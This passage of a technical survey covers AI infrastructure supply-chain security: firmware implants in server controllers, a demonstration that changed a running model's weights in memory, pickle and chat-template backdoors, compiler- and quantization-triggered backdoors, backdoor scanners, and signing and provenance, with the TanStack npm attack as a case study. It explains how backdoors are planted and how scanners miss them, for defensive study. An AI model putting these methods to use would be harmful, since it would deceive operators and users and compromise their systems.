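Public information about current practice is incomplete and comes mostly from operators and the makers of their tools. NICo's firmware check between customers goes further than IBM's process did at the time of Cloudborne, but a tool's defaults don't show what a particular cloud provider does, because providers can add their own steps.

Another approach is to stop customers from writing to the firmware. Amazon says a dedicated security chip in its Nitro servers controls every attempt to write to the firmware storage. If the chip works as described, a customer cannot leave an implant there even with full control of the operating system. Cloudflare, which runs its own servers, says that on machines without such a barrier, malware on the main system can reach the BMC through the internal connections between them. An attacker may therefore not need access to the management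 network.

Operators can also compile and run their own BMC firmware. In *Leaping Ahead with OpenBMC*, Truong and Weiss describe how the bare-metal provider Equinix Metal set out to replace the server makers' BMC firmware with OpenBMC, an open-source alternative. An operator who compiles the firmware knows which bytes should be in the chip, so they don't need a reference value from the server maker. However, they have to maintain the firmware and fix its flaws themselves.

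### GPUs, network cards and drives

Erasing a drive removes the data on it but not the firmware in its controller. In 2015 Kaspersky reported that a group it called Equation had malware that could reprogram the firmware of hard drives from more than a dozen brands. The altered firmware survived formatting and reinstallation, and it could set aside a hidden area of the disk for the attackers. Kaspersky also noted that most drives accept new firmware but provide no way to read the existing firmware back. Replacing a suspect drive is therefore safer than trying to clean it, because the operator cannot compute the firmware's digest and has to rely on what the drive reports.

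A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own operating system. Reinstalling that system, as NICo does at intake, removes any implant in it but may leave one in the DPU's firmware. A compromised DPU is a greater risk than an ordinary network card would be because it may be able to read and change the server's main memory.

GPU firmware is more tightly controlled. NVIDIA signs it, and recent data-centre GPUs reject firmware without a valid signature. They can also report their measurements to a remote verifier, which a later section covers. These protections make it difficult for an outsider to put an implant in a GPU, but they don't stop someone who can sign firmware in NVIDIA's name.

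### Flaws disclosed in 2026

An attacker needs access to firmware before putting an implant in it. Several flaws disclosed in 2026 provide part of that access, but they are coding mistakes, and their disclosure is not evidence that anyone has used them to plant an implant.

runZero, which makes tools for finding devices on networks, presented research on BMCs at the Black Hat security conference in August. Its review of earlier work listed published weaknesses going back to 2013. On 15 September, todb (2026), in *Lights Out*, disclosed critical flaws in the way OpenBMC firmware implements IPMI, a remote management protocol from the 1990s. Some let an attacker get past the login, and others let a user with limited rights gain more. Changing the factory password, as NICo does at intake, is no defence against someone who can skip the login. Keeping the BMC on a separate management network helps,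 as does turning IPMI off.

An attacker who gets into a BMC may still be unable to replace its firmware. If the BMC accepts only updates with a valid signature, the attacker also needs a flaw in the signature check or a signed older version with a flaw of its own. Some flaws make this easier by letting the attacker run code directly on the BMC. Eclypsium describes an earlier flaw of this kind in the BMC of NVIDIA's DGX servers, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. A remote attacker without a password could have used it to run code on the BMC and, according to Eclypsium, add a lasting backdoor to the firmware.

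The UEFI flaw of October 2026 affects a wider range of machines. Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, reports that it is in EDK2, the open-source code that virtually all major server makers use as the basis for their UEFI firmware. The flaw, CVE-2026-97631, is a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data to an area of memory than the area can hold. An attacker can use it to run code inside the firmware while the server boots.

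Harper also describes limits on the attack. It works only with certain network boot settings and only for a few moments during startup, and the attacker has to adapt it to the specific hardware. These conditions rule out most home and office computers. They are less reassuring for AI data centres, where tools such as NICo routinely boot servers over the network. A server with the vulnerable settings would be exposed during provisioning, when the operator expects to be replacing everything on it.

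Code that runs this way disappears when the server restarts unless the attacker also writes it to disk or flash, and write protection may prevent writing to flash. Server makers have begun to release patches that close the flaw, but a patch may not remove an existing implant, especially one that interferes with updates as iLOBleed did.

### Changing a model's answers from below the operating system

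A demonstration published on 29 October 2026 showed what an attacker with this kind of access could do to an AI model. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the demonstration as a partnership with NVIDIA, and the full report is titled *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*. The researchers used an NVIDIA computing platform but said the attack could also work on other manufacturers' hardware.

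Researchers attacked a server from its data processing unit (DPU) or its baseboard management controller (BMC). *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) explains that an attacker with access to the DPU can read and change code and data in the server's memory if certain protections are off. The researchers used this access to change the weights of a running model, which then gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In a second example, from *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care immediately. The attack took less than a minute, and the model's users saw no sign of it.

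Ordinary security tools run on the main operating system and look for malicious programs and altered files. This attack changes only the copy of the model in memory, so the model file on the disk still matches its digest. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the report as calling this an "integrity gap" between the file that the operator verified and the running model.

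A change in memory lasts only until the server loads the model again, but an implant in the DPU's or BMC's firmware could repeat the change after every restart and after every reinstallation that does not overwrite that firmware. The demonstration did not need such an implant because the researchers started with the access they needed.

The report also covers models that write software. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes its warning that a small change could make a model more likely to weaken a program's security checks or choose an unsafe library. Other people who used the model's code would then have the attacker's flaws in their software. This is a plausible extension of the two examples, but it is probably harder to steer a model towards one specific kind of insecure code, without making its other work noticeably worse, than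 to shift a single forecast.

Both partners have a commercial interest in the result. Eclypsium sells products that monitor firmware, and in December 2025 it announced that it had joined Inception, NVIDIA's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025). NVIDIA had just introduced its own security platform. However, Kalaycı reports that two independent hardware security specialists who reviewed the findings at CNN's request both found them credible.

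NVIDIA did not dispute the demonstration. According to 何, a company spokesperson said that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory access protections block this route. The usual protection is the IOMMU, a part of the processor that limits which areas of memory each device can reach. The practical risk therefore depends on how many AI servers run without it. Such servers may not be rare. In the troubleshooting notes for its NCCL library, NVIDIA warns that this kind of protection can slow direct transfers between GPUs or make them hang, and suggests disabling it in the BIOS on some systems. An operator who follows that advice to speed up training may also give the DPU access to the model's weights.

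## Model files, model compilers and inference engines as carriers

Eclypsium's demonstration relied on access to a server's memory, which an attacker who supplies the model does not need. The backdoor can be code inside the model file or behaviour trained into the weights. A backdoor can also appear when the operator converts a model to run faster or use less memory.

### Pickle files

Many developers save models with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python runs when it loads the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. A small interpreter inside Python works through the list and keeps its intermediate results on a stack. Most instructions only put numbers or text on the stack, but some import a function from a Python module on the machine, and others call that function with arguments from the stack.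 Ordinary models need to import and call functions this way to rebuild their internal objects. An attacker can use the same instructions to import a function that passes commands to the operating system and call it with a command of their choice. The command runs while the model is loading, with the permissions of the program that loads it.

According to Cesarano and Monperrus, researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face in February 2024 that ran malicious code this way. Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues found pickle-based files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, including models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Older models add to the exposure. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a study in which monthly downloads of pickle model repositories rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025.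 According to *PickleBall* (2025), 21% of models were available only as pickle files.

One defence is a restricted loader, which runs only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, now loads only weights by default. Restricted loaders can fail to load harmless models; PickleBall, a restricted loader, rejected 51 of 252 in its own evaluation. They can also have flaws. Cherny (2026), in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*, reported one that let a malicious file bypass PyTorch's weights-only mode. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) describes a flaw in another library, where opening a malicious model file could run the attacker's code.

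Scanners inspect a model file before anyone loads it. Most compare the functions the file imports with lists of safe and dangerous ones, which works poorly because harmless and malicious files can use the same function. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25.1%) in Qin and colleagues' test. In Hugging Face's own results, 2,998 of 8,859 files carry a "caution" label, and operators will tend to ignore a warning that appears on a third of files.

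Scanners also miss attacks. Pickle lets a short numeric code stand for a function. Qin and colleagues found that a file can change the table of codes while it loads, so the dangerous function's name never appears as an import. ModelScan, another common scanner, missed every example of this attack. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, follows the interpreter's steps without carrying out the dangerous ones, then assesses how the file uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. The same team built the scanner and the benchmark, so DITTO may do less well against attacks they did not think of.

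### What safetensors removes and what remains

Safetensors, a newer format from Hugging Face, stores only arrays of numbers and descriptive text called metadata. The file contains no instructions, so reading it runs no code from the model's maker and avoids the pickle problem. However, repositories that have moved to safetensors often keep the old pickle copy too, and a program may still load it.

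Even when a model's file format is safe, the software that reads its metadata can run an attacker's code. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found this flaw in three libraries: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok from Apple and a Swiss university. Each passed settings from the model's metadata to a helper called Hydra, which is meant to create objects of a given type but will call any function named in the settings. An attacker could therefore run a command by putting it in the metadata. The safetensors format did not protect users of Uni2TS and FlexTok, which work only with safetensors files. All three teams fixed their libraries in 2025, and Unit 42 had found no malicious use by December of that year.

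Chat models also come with a chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into the single text the model expects, with markers for who is speaking. GGUF, the most common format for compressed models, stores the template and the weights in one file, and the inference engine runs the template on every request.

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to chat templates. When a user's message contains a chosen phrase, the altered template inserts a hidden instruction at the top of the prompt, ahead of the operator's instructions. They tested 18 models on four inference engines. With the phrase present, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average, and in another test the models inserted the attacker's web links more than 80% of the time. Without the phrase, the models worked as before. Hugging Face's automated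 scans flagged none of the altered files.

A backdoor in a GGUF file's chat template leaves the weights unchanged, so examining them does not reveal it. The digest of the whole file changes, but the operator often has no reference value from the original maker to compare it with, because AI laboratories usually publish full-precision weights and volunteers make the GGUF files that people run. A more practical check is to compare the template, which is readable text, with the one the laboratory published. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates in more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, so a registry could review them all.

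An altered inference engine could insert the same instruction without changing any model file. But the engine is an ordinary program, so the operator can check it like any other binary.

### Compilers

Before deployment, operators often use a compiler to translate a model into a program optimised for a particular processor. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues showed in *ImpNet* (2022) that an altered compiler can insert a backdoor during this translation. The training data and the original model stay clean, so inspecting them does not reveal the backdoor. The attack requires control of the compiler, and an operator who compares the compiler's digest with a good reference value would detect the alteration.

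*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker alters only the model, and the official compiler activates the backdoor. Compilers reorder arithmetic to make it faster, and because computers round intermediate results, (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). In ordinary models, Chen and colleagues measured differences of at most about a millionth, too small to change any answer in their sample.

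The attack uses this tiny difference to activate a backdoor only in the compiled model. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and sets a threshold early in the network. When the trigger is present, the value at that point falls just below the threshold in the original model and just above it in the compiled one. The attacker then retrains the later layers to produce a chosen output only when the value is above the threshold.

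Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with three compilers, on a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, the trigger did no better than chance, and four backdoor detectors rated the models much like clean ones. After compilation, the trigger worked at least 96.6% of the time. On images without the trigger, the compiled and original models agreed at least 99.9% of the time. The method also worked on two small language models that classify text, but Chen and colleagues did not test it on large chat models.

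Testing one compiled copy of a model may not be enough if the operator deploys a copy compiled with a different compiler or for different hardware. Chen and colleagues made one backdoor that worked 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU, but only at chance level with five other combinations of compiler and hardware.

### Quantizers

A quantizer stores each weight with fewer bits, often 4 or 8 instead of 16, so that the model fits in less memory. In the simplest method, with step size *s*, it replaces a weight *w* with

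> *ŵ* = *s* · round(*w*/*s*).

Quantization rounds every weight between *ŵ* − *s*/2 and *ŵ* + *s*/2 to *ŵ*, so many different full-precision models become the same quantized model. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) used this for a three-step attack that builds on earlier work.

1. The attacker trains a model to misbehave.
2. For each weight, the attacker computes the range of values that the quantizer rounds to the same result.
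3. The attacker retrains the model to behave well, while keeping every weight inside its range.

A backdoored model can behave well at full precision and return to its earlier misbehavior when quantized. Dardini and colleagues trained two translation models to swap "friendly" and "hostile" in military messages translated from English to Ukrainian. Neither model swapped any of the terms at full precision, but after quantization they swapped between 56% and 85% of them. The messages were synthetic and templated, which may have made the swap easier to learn.

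The attacker has to guess which quantizer the victim will use. One attack designed for an 8-bit method swapped 84% of the terms under that method, 46% under a common 4-bit method called NF4, and 5% under two other 4-bit methods.

*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that depends less on this guess and leaves the main model alone. The attacker publishes only an adapter, a small file that adjusts a model for one task. Quantizing the main model's weights *W* introduces the rounding error *Q*(*W*) − *W*. The attacker trains the adapter to answer correctly when this error is absent and to give the attacker's answer on a chosen topic when it is present. An adapter for content moderation could label requests about illegal drugs as safe, but only after the operator quantizes the main model.

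Li and colleagues trained each adapter against five quantization methods. The attack still succeeded with tools they had not used in training, in 40% to 78% of cases at 4 bits and 12% to 16% at 8 bits.

| Work | Models | Attack success before conversion | Attack success after conversion | Effect on normal work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Six image classifiers | Chance level | 96.6–100% | Accuracy up to 3 points below a clean model's |
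| Dardini and colleagues | Two translation models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights | 0% | 56–85% | Translation score 2 to 6 points lower after quantization |
| Li and colleagues | Adapters for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-4B | 0–7% | 48–100% | At most 5.4 points below a clean adapter, except for one case 14 points below |

*AGENTQ* (2026) extends the attack to agents, which are models that act by calling other programs. In one test with a harmless question about investment returns, the quantized agent called the attacker's tool in all ten runs, and the full-precision agent never did.

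Digests are little help against these attacks because the model is the file its maker published and the compiler or quantizer is genuine. Quantization usually gives the same result each time, so a second party who repeated it would get the same backdoored file and confirm that nobody had tampered with the conversion.

The operator has to test the converted model. Li and colleagues propose asking the model the same questions before and after quantization, and rejecting the quantized version if too many correct answers become wrong in any category. Across 15 combinations of five quantization methods and three tasks, this test caught the malicious adapter in every trial for 14 combinations and in 99% of trials for the other. It wrongly rejected clean adapters in 4% of trials for one combination, 1% for another and none for the rest.

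The test's result depends on which questions it includes. For moderation, Li and colleagues allowed 12.5% of the answers in a category to be wrong, so a backdoor on a narrow topic that came up in only one question out of twenty would probably pass. An operator who finds a problem may be able to repair the model. Li and colleagues largely removed the backdoor by retraining the adapter on up to 256 trusted examples, and *ReQOR* (2026) proposes using the full-precision model's good behaviour to guide repair of the quantized one.

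### Why nobody can recompute a trained model's digest

A model can also learn a backdoor. The attacker adds training examples that pair a trigger with the unwanted behaviour, and training spreads the association across the weights. The resulting model contains no suspicious code, and the backdoor works without the model being converted first.

As with any binary, a matching digest shows only that the operator has the file its maker published. Rebuilding the software from source and comparing digests would have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, but retraining a model usually cannot provide the same check, even if the laboratory shares its code and data. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that GPUs do not always carry out operations in the same order, which changes the rounding, and that the software may choose different routines from one run to the next. These differences grow over millions of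 training steps, so two runs produce different weights and digests even when neither has been tampered with.

If an intruder in a laboratory's training cluster adds a backdoor to a model before the laboratory signs it, an outsider cannot detect the tampering by repeating the training on clean machines and comparing digests, because the digests would differ even without the backdoor.

Cesarano and Monperrus suggest that others repeat only the steps that always give the same result, such as preparing the data and quantizing the finished model, and compare digests. For training, the operator would instead rely on a signed record that the laboratory followed a stated procedure. This leaves less to take on trust, but whoever controls the training machines may also control the record. Even a repeatable training run would reproduce the backdoor if the data contained the poisoned examples, just as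 rebuilding XZ from its altered archive reproduced the XZ backdoor.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automatic gate that checks a model's format, signatures and training records before anyone uses it. The paper acknowledges that analysing the files cannot reliably find a backdoor in the model's behaviour.

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical test. They consider a customer who pays someone else to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. They prove separate results for customers who can only run the model and those who can also examine its weights.

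The result for a customer who can only run the model applies to any classifier *h*. The trainer creates a pair of signing keys and delivers a modified classifier *h*′:

> *h*′(*x*) = the trainer's chosen answer if *x* contains a valid signature, and *h*(*x*) otherwise.

The trainer can hide the signature in tiny changes to the input, such as to its pixel values. Without the private key, the customer cannot forge a signature, and so cannot find any input on which *h*′ and *h* differ. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. It does not cover a customer who looks inside the model, where the signature check may be visible.

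A stronger result applies even when the customer has full access to the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple models. In these models, the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the last layer. The trainer follows the normal training method but secretly draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Someone who knows the pattern can change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. To tell these numbers from numbers drawn the normal way, the customer would have to solve a problem that the proof assumes to be hard. For one type of model, this problem is related to lattice cryptography, and for the other it is a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis.

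The theorem does not prove that backdoors in today's large language models are undetectable, because those models adjust all their layers during training and the proof for customers who can see the weights does not cover such models. An attacker may also use a cruder method that leaves traces. Even if nobody can detect a backdoor, it may be possible to disable it, for example by adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers.

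The attack on the simple models also depends on the trainer choosing the random numbers. A customer could defeat it by supplying those numbers and checking that the trainer used them. This check would be harder for a large model, because repeating a training run does not produce exactly the same result.

### Scanning open-weight models

Several groups have tried to find backdoors in models whose weights are public. Language models tend to memorise some of their training examples, including poisoned ones, and Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner relies on this. It has the model generate text, looks for fragments that recur, and tests whether any of them changes the model's output and internal activity in a way typical of a trigger.

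*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models (88%) whose backdoor produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, a scanner with a true false alarm rate of 20% would still have about a one in twenty chance of raising none. For backdoors that made models write insecure code, which varies more than a fixed response, the scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models.

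*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) questions the first step. The researchers built a model that reacted to obsessive interest in a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter and had it generate 512 texts, only one of which was related to the backdoor. They were promoting a rival method and did not run the full scanner, but the objection is reasonable because a trigger such as a topic or tone has no fixed wording to recur in the output.

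Another scanner, BAIT, looks for responses that a model seems unusually likely to produce. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT missed backdoors triggered by input length but raised no false alarms on the clean models.

Some backdoor detection methods need only the ability to run the model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed each model's answers back to it as new prompts. Across six backdoored models, this loop found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt. In one of the six, neither method found a trigger. The loop also gave two false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean models. At that rate, a scan of 142 rounds, the number used on one of the models, would wrongly flag about one clean model in five. Both false alarms came from Llama-3.2, so the rate probably differs between models.

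Other methods examine the weights directly, such as the detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which looks at how further training changed them. It initially flagged two of six clean models by mistake, because their makers had trained them with smaller steps than the others. After a correction for the size of the changes, it flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in that test. The models were small, and the detection threshold for one model family was based on a single clean example.

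All these scanners rely on the whole backdoor being in the model. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) describes a backdoor split between the model and the hardware. When the trigger appears, the altered weights produce only a faint internal signal. Compromised hardware detects the signal and supplies a key that makes the model give the attacker's response. Microsoft's scanner did not recover the trigger in any test of this attack. On clean hardware, the model gives a harmless answer even when the trigger is present, so testing it on a trusted machine would not reveal the backdoor.

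## Hashes, signatures, transparency logs and build provenance

Since scanners miss some backdoors, operators still depend heavily on knowing where a file came from. Before running a file, they can compare its digest with one they recorded earlier, verify the maker's signature, look for the file in a public log, and read a signed record of how it was built. Each check adds something the others lack, but in May 2026 attackers published packages that passed all of them.

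### Pinned digests

A developer pins a file by recording its digest in a list, and the installer rejects any file whose digest doesn't match. JavaScript and Python tools can generate this list, called a lockfile, for a project's direct dependencies and everything those depend on.

Pinning protects against changes made after the developer recorded the file's digest. Nobody can then replace the file unnoticed, even with the maker's password or signing key. But the developer usually gets the digest from the same registry as the file, so if the file was already malicious by then, the lockfile will keep reinstalling it. Every update carries the same risk because a new version needs a new digest.

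A digest also identifies a file without identifying who made it. A signature does both.

### Signatures

With the maker's private key *sk* and public key *pk*, the signature *σ* on a file *b* works as follows:

> *σ* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*b*)), and the user accepts *b* if Verify(*pk*, *H*(*b*), *σ*) succeeds.

One public key can replace a long list of digests. Microsoft introduced signatures for Windows programs in 1996. Debian, a Linux distribution, signs an index of its repository, so one signature can cover thousands of packages.

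*Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) argues that signatures matter most once a file leaves a registry such as PyPI, because the registry's own protections, though improved, don't travel with it. Companies fetch packages through their own caches and public mirrors, or carry them on removable media into networks with no internet connection. The recipient can check a signature at the end of any of these routes. The argument applies to many AI clusters, which download models and containers once and then distribute them internally.

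A valid signature does not mean the file is current. An attacker who controls a mirror can offer an old version with a known flaw, and its signature will still verify. Signing also depends on the user having the right public key and the maker keeping the private key safe.

### Transparency logs

Someone with a software maker's private key can sign two different files under the same version number, one for the public and one for a single victim. Both signatures verify, and only the victim receives the second file.

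A transparency log makes this harder to hide. It is a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot change or remove them without leaving evidence. If the victim's installer rejects any file that isn't in the log, the attacker has to publish the malicious file's digest there before the victim will install it. The real maker, or anyone else watching the log, can then notice a release that should not exist.

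The evidence comes from the way the operator combines the digests. For a log with four entries, *e*₁ to *e*₄, the operator computes a single digest called the root,

> *r* = *H*( *H*(*H*(*e*₁), *H*(*e*₂)), *H*(*H*(*e*₃), *H*(*e*₄)) ),

and signs it. Changing any entry changes *r*. To prove that *e*₃ is in the log, the operator sends the user *H*(*e*₄) and *H*(*H*(*e*₁), *H*(*e*₂)), and the user recomputes *r*. The proof grows slowly with the size of the log, so about 30 digests are enough for a billion entries. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

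A transparency log prevents nothing if nobody monitors it. A dishonest operator could also keep two logs and show the victim a different root from everyone else's. The usual remedy is for independent parties to compare the roots they have received. Logs typically store digests and signatures, not the files, so an observer who finds an unexpected entry knows that another version exists but may have no copy to examine.

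### Sigstore and build provenance

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which build system made a file, from which source, and by which workflow (the script that an automated pipeline follows). Many open-source projects sign these statements with Sigstore, a free public service that removes the need to store a long-term private key.

1. The pipeline asks GitHub for an identity token, a short-lived statement of which repository, workflow and branch is running.
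2. The pipeline creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the public key, with the token, to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio.
3. Fulcio issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links the key to the identity in the token.
4. The pipeline signs the attestation, which contains the file's digest, and discards the private key.
5. Sigstore's transparency log, Rekor, records the signature.

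Registries also accept identity tokens in place of a publishing password. PyPI and npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, call this trusted publishing.

How much an attestation is worth depends on who could have interfered with the build. The SLSA specification grades this in levels.

| SLSA build level | What it requires | Whom the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record, which need not be signed | Everyone who could have written or changed the record |
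| 2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the record | The platform, and every developer who can influence the pipeline |
| 3 | A platform that also isolates builds from one another and keeps signing keys out of their reach | The platform, and whoever writes the build instructions it follows |

Level 1 helps catch honest mistakes, such as a release built from the wrong commit, but an attacker can easily forge the record. Level 2 stops an outsider who publishes a package under a confusingly similar name, because the outsider cannot obtain an attestation that names the real project's repository, but it offers no protection against someone who gets code into the real pipeline.

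SLSA Level 3 is meant to limit what such a person can do. On GitHub, a project currently reaches it by calling a shared workflow that someone else maintains, instead of writing its own. SLSA acknowledges that the user then relies on whoever controls the shared workflow, so the user still has to trust someone, but fewer people than before.

### Signed models, and how often anyone checks

A model usually arrives as a folder containing several weight files, settings and a tokenizer, the component that splits text into units. Signing only the weights would let an attacker alter the rest undetected. Model-signing tools therefore compute a digest of every file and sign the list of digests. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of such a tool in April 2025, and NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its catalogue.

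A laboratory's signature does not cover the quantized versions that volunteers make. A volunteer can sign the new file, but the user then has to decide whether to trust the volunteer.

Claims about how a laboratory trained a model are even less well protected. Tan and colleagues observe that these claims are rarely tied cryptographically to the files they describe. They suggest signing a statement that contains the model's digest and identifiers for the training data, code, software versions, settings and hardware. Including the digest prevents anyone from attaching a good model's record to a different model. Their gate quarantines any model whose evidence is missing, which would probably include a large share of public models today. Their position paper contains no measurements.

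A signature protects only people whose software checks it. Registries can count signatures, but the checks happen on users' machines, so good figures on checking are scarce. Kalu and Davis describe the adoption of signing as inconsistent, especially in open source, because it means extra work for both makers and users, who have little incentive to do it.

In May 2023, PyPI stopped accepting PGP signatures, an older type of signature. Developers had used 1,069 different keys over the previous three years, and PyPI found that only 36% of them could be meaningfully verified. Even if every signature had come from a verifiable key, the signatures would have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded in that time. Sigstore removes the problem of finding the right key, but users still have to run the check, which on npm takes a separate command.

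### TanStack, 11 May 2026

TanStack is a set of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. According to the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, two per package, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. Installing any of them ran a program that stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and login keys.

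The program was also a worm that looked for other packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of them. SLSA puts the total at more than 170 packages. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, attributes the attack to TeamPCP, the group behind the Trivy compromise in March. The infected packages Kurmi lists include the npm and PyPI libraries for calling Mistral's models, and guardrails-ai, a Python library for checking model outputs.

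The attackers used three weaknesses in sequence.

1. **An outsider's code ran with the project's own privileges.** Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project by opening a pull request. One of TanStack's automatic jobs ran the proposed code inside the trusted repository. The attackers opened a harmless-looking pull request with malicious code hidden in it.
2. **The malicious code altered a shared cache.** GitHub's pipelines store downloaded packages in a cache to save time, and jobs with very different privileges can share it. The attackers' code stored altered packages under the label that TanStack's release job would later look up.
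3. **The release job exposed its identity token.** When maintainers merged unrelated changes, the release job loaded the altered cache and ran the attackers' code. That code read the job's identity token from memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

TanStack's tests failed during the job, so the pipeline skipped its publishing step. By then the attackers' code had the token and did not need that step. The attackers did not steal an npm password or change the release workflow.

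The table shows what each check would have revealed to someone installing a TanStack package that evening.

| Check | What the user would have seen | Warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Digest pinned before the attack | The installer kept the older version, for most packages one from 15 March | Not needed, as the malicious version was never installed |
| Digest of the new version, from npm | A match, because npm had received the malicious file | No |
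| Signature and publisher | A valid signature and the usual publisher | No |
| Transparency log | An entry for TanStack's release pipeline, the same for every user | No |
| Provenance | The right repository, release workflow, main branch and build service | No |
| Result of the pipeline run | Failed | Yes, but standard tools don't look at it |
| Contents compared with the previous version | Many more files, and a much larger package | Yes |

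A transparency log works well for exposing a file meant for one victim, but these attackers sent the same file to everyone. If TanStack's maintainers had been monitoring the log, they could have noticed entries for releases they had not made.

The malicious package's contents were conspicuous. In Kurmi's example, the clean version had 101 files and unpacked to about 0.9 megabytes, while the malicious version had 124 files and unpacked to about 3.2 megabytes. Most of the increase in size came from a single 2.3-megabyte file stored outside the two folders the package was supposed to contain.

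The package also had a new dependency, which came from the attackers' fork of TanStack's repository. Its address appeared to point to TanStack's own repository because GitHub makes commits from forks available under the original project's address. Even a reviewer who read the address carefully could have accepted it.

Outside researchers noticed the attack on TanStack's npm packages within about 20 minutes. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that TanStack had no internal alert and learned of the attack from these researchers. TanStack also acknowledged that the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malware had not broken the tests.

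Twenty minutes was still long enough for the attack to cause damage. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that it led to a ransom incident at the company, which makes monitoring software. The company's investigation found the intrusion was confined to its GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

Package managers can refuse any version younger than a set age, such as one day, which would have protected most users. Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) recommends this delay. It works only if somebody examines new releases in the meantime, but security companies scan npm automatically and don't have to install packages for real use to do so. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes unless the operator makes an exception.

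### Level 2, level 3 and what the maker intended

Several reports, including Kurmi's, described the malicious packages as having valid level 3 attestations. SLSA replied that the attestations were valid but that the build platform did not meet level 3. The provenance built into npm achieves level 2, which does not require builds to be isolated from one another.

At SLSA level 3, a build must not be able to access the platform's secrets, affect the environment of a later build, or put false entries into a cache that another build uses. The attack on TanStack broke all three rules. The SLSA project concludes that a level 3 platform would have prevented the cache poisoning and so the attack. The project has an interest in defending its own specification, but its argument is sound because the attackers got into the release job through the poisoned cache.

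SLSA Level 3 would not have fixed the job that ran outsiders' code with the project's privileges, because SLSA does not assess whether a workflow's settings are safe. Attackers have exploited the same mistake elsewhere to steal publishing credentials.

Provenance also can't establish that the producer wanted to release what the pipeline built. If the source is malicious, as in the October attack on LiteLLM, an isolated platform will build it as written and sign an accurate record of the build. According to SLSA, provenance does not show whether the code that ran was the code its producer meant to run.

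SLSA's newer Source Track records how a commit entered a repository, including whether the project required a review and which accounts took part. Users can add their own rules to reject releases whose source lacks that evidence. A registry or maintainer can also raise an alarm when a package appears during a failed pipeline run. The SLSA project believes such an alarm would have exposed the TanStack attack within minutes.

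Few organisations can check all this for thousands of dependencies. SLSA therefore defines a signed summary. A verifier examines the evidence once and publishes its verdict in the summary, and others check only that. This makes the work practical, but users must trust one more party. Users could also install packages from an independent rebuilder, whose machines would not have shared TanStack's poisoned cache.

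### Red Hat, 1 June 2026

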